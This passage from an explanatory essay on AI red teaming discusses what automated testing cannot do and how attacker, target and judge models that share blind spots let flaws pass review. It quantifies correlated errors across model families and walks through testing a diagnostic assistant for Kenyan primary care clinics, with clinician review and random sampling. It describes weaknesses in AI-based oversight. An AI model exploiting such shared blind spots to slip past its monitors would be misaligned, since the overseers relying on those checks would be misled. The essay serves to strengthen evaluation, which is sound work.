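But people had to set those goals, and CSET (2024) noted after DEF CON that software for automating tests can't decide which failures to test for. To discourage careless approval, the hospital could, for example, ask a nurse for a verdict before showing the AI's. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation can also limit people's chances to develop their skills. In the longer term, someone who never attacks a model may well become worse at judging attacks.

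As long as conditions stay the same, people need to define a harm only once, and AI can then check for it indefinitely. But a new clinic or a new group of users can bring harms that people haven't defined yet.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. If the attacker never generates a case that the target mishandles, and the judge wouldn't flag the mistake anyway, the target will pass the test despite the flaw. The first PersonaTeaming study used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. In Park and colleagues' study, the AI helpers and the chatbot all ran on Gemini 2.5 models.

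Using models from different developers sounds like an easy remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on true-or-false claims. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average the researchers found within model families using one method, 4.2% would. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the share to 3.3%. Cutting each model's error rate from 10% to 7% would reduce it further, to 2.8%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

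Mixing model families had an even smaller measured benefit. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the rate of shared acceptance of false claims was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing gave no benefit.

They also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If two judges each accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. But the check misses cases where both judges confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

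More accurate judges should help, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. A different kind of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built for making decisions.

People's mistakes seem to be less alike than models' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Forecasting isn't the same as judging harm, and nurses trained at the same hospital may share assumptions too. Still, the difference is a good reason to have people check some of the cases on which every model agrees.

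### A medical assistant moves to Kenya

Suppose a company has an assistant that suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors in a rich English-speaking country, and wants to offer it to primary care clinics in Kenya. The assistant may work well there. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a study in Rwanda in which leading models scored higher than local clinicians on written cases, and their scores dropped only slightly in Kinyarwanda. But the company still has to find out what assumptions are built into its own assistant.

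**Naming the changed conditions** should start with people who work in or use the clinics. They would know that care often comes from a clinical officer with a three-year diploma and no senior colleague to ask. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 3.9 in the OECD countries, so patients may be unable to follow advice to "see a specialist this week". People should finish their own list before they see suggestions from AI, so that the suggestions don't anchor them. AI could then search local guidelines and records for conditions they missed. People also chose the factors for RoboART.

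**Generating the cases** is mostly a job for AI, because it involves combining known conditions many times. Ten conditions, 20 complaints and three ways of writing (English, Swahili and a mixture) make 600 cases. Kenyan clinicians should check a sample, especially the Swahili text. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions and found that average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, though the gap was much smaller for the strongest models. When medical experts corrected the machine translations, Swahili scores changed by an average of 3.8 points, up or down. Uncorrected translations could therefore make a model look better or worse in Swahili than it is.

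**Judging harm** should stay with clinicians who know the setting, although AI can help choose what they read. Harm depends partly on patients' preferences and the limits of the health system (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025), so an automatic comparison with official guidelines would miss much of it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. The AI's guidance fitted local guidelines in all but 14 cases but included actively harmful recommendations in 115. In at least 101 cases, therefore, the guidance fitted the guidelines and still included a harmful recommendation.

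An AI judge could instead score each answer as a physician would, but HealMed's judge agreed well with experts on Thai answers (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) and barely on Japanese ones (0.11). HealMed didn't measure agreement in Swahili, so the company would have to do so itself.

Clinicians don't need to read all 600 answers. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a project that sent an expert panel only the 6.4% of items its model kept failing. Reviewing only visible failures would miss blind spots that the model and the AI judge share, so the company should add a random sample of the rest. If the judge flags 60 answers, clinicians could read those 60 and a random 100 of the other 540, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If none of the 100 is harmful, the rule from drug trials gives an upper bound of about 3%, or 16 harmful answers among the 540. The company should also set aside time for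 the reviews. In the Kenyan clinics, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes.

**Retesting after a repair** needs both people and AI. AI should rerun all 600 cases after every change, because this is tedious for people and easy to automate. The company should use the same version of the AI judge for every run, or rescore the old answers whenever the judge changes. Otherwise, as Park and colleagues note, a fall in failures could come from a change in the judge. Clinicians who didn't write the first list should then add new conditions, since the engineers will have seen the old ones. After a limited launch, clinicians should also review a random sample of real consultations, including those in which neither the assistant nor its user flagged a problem.
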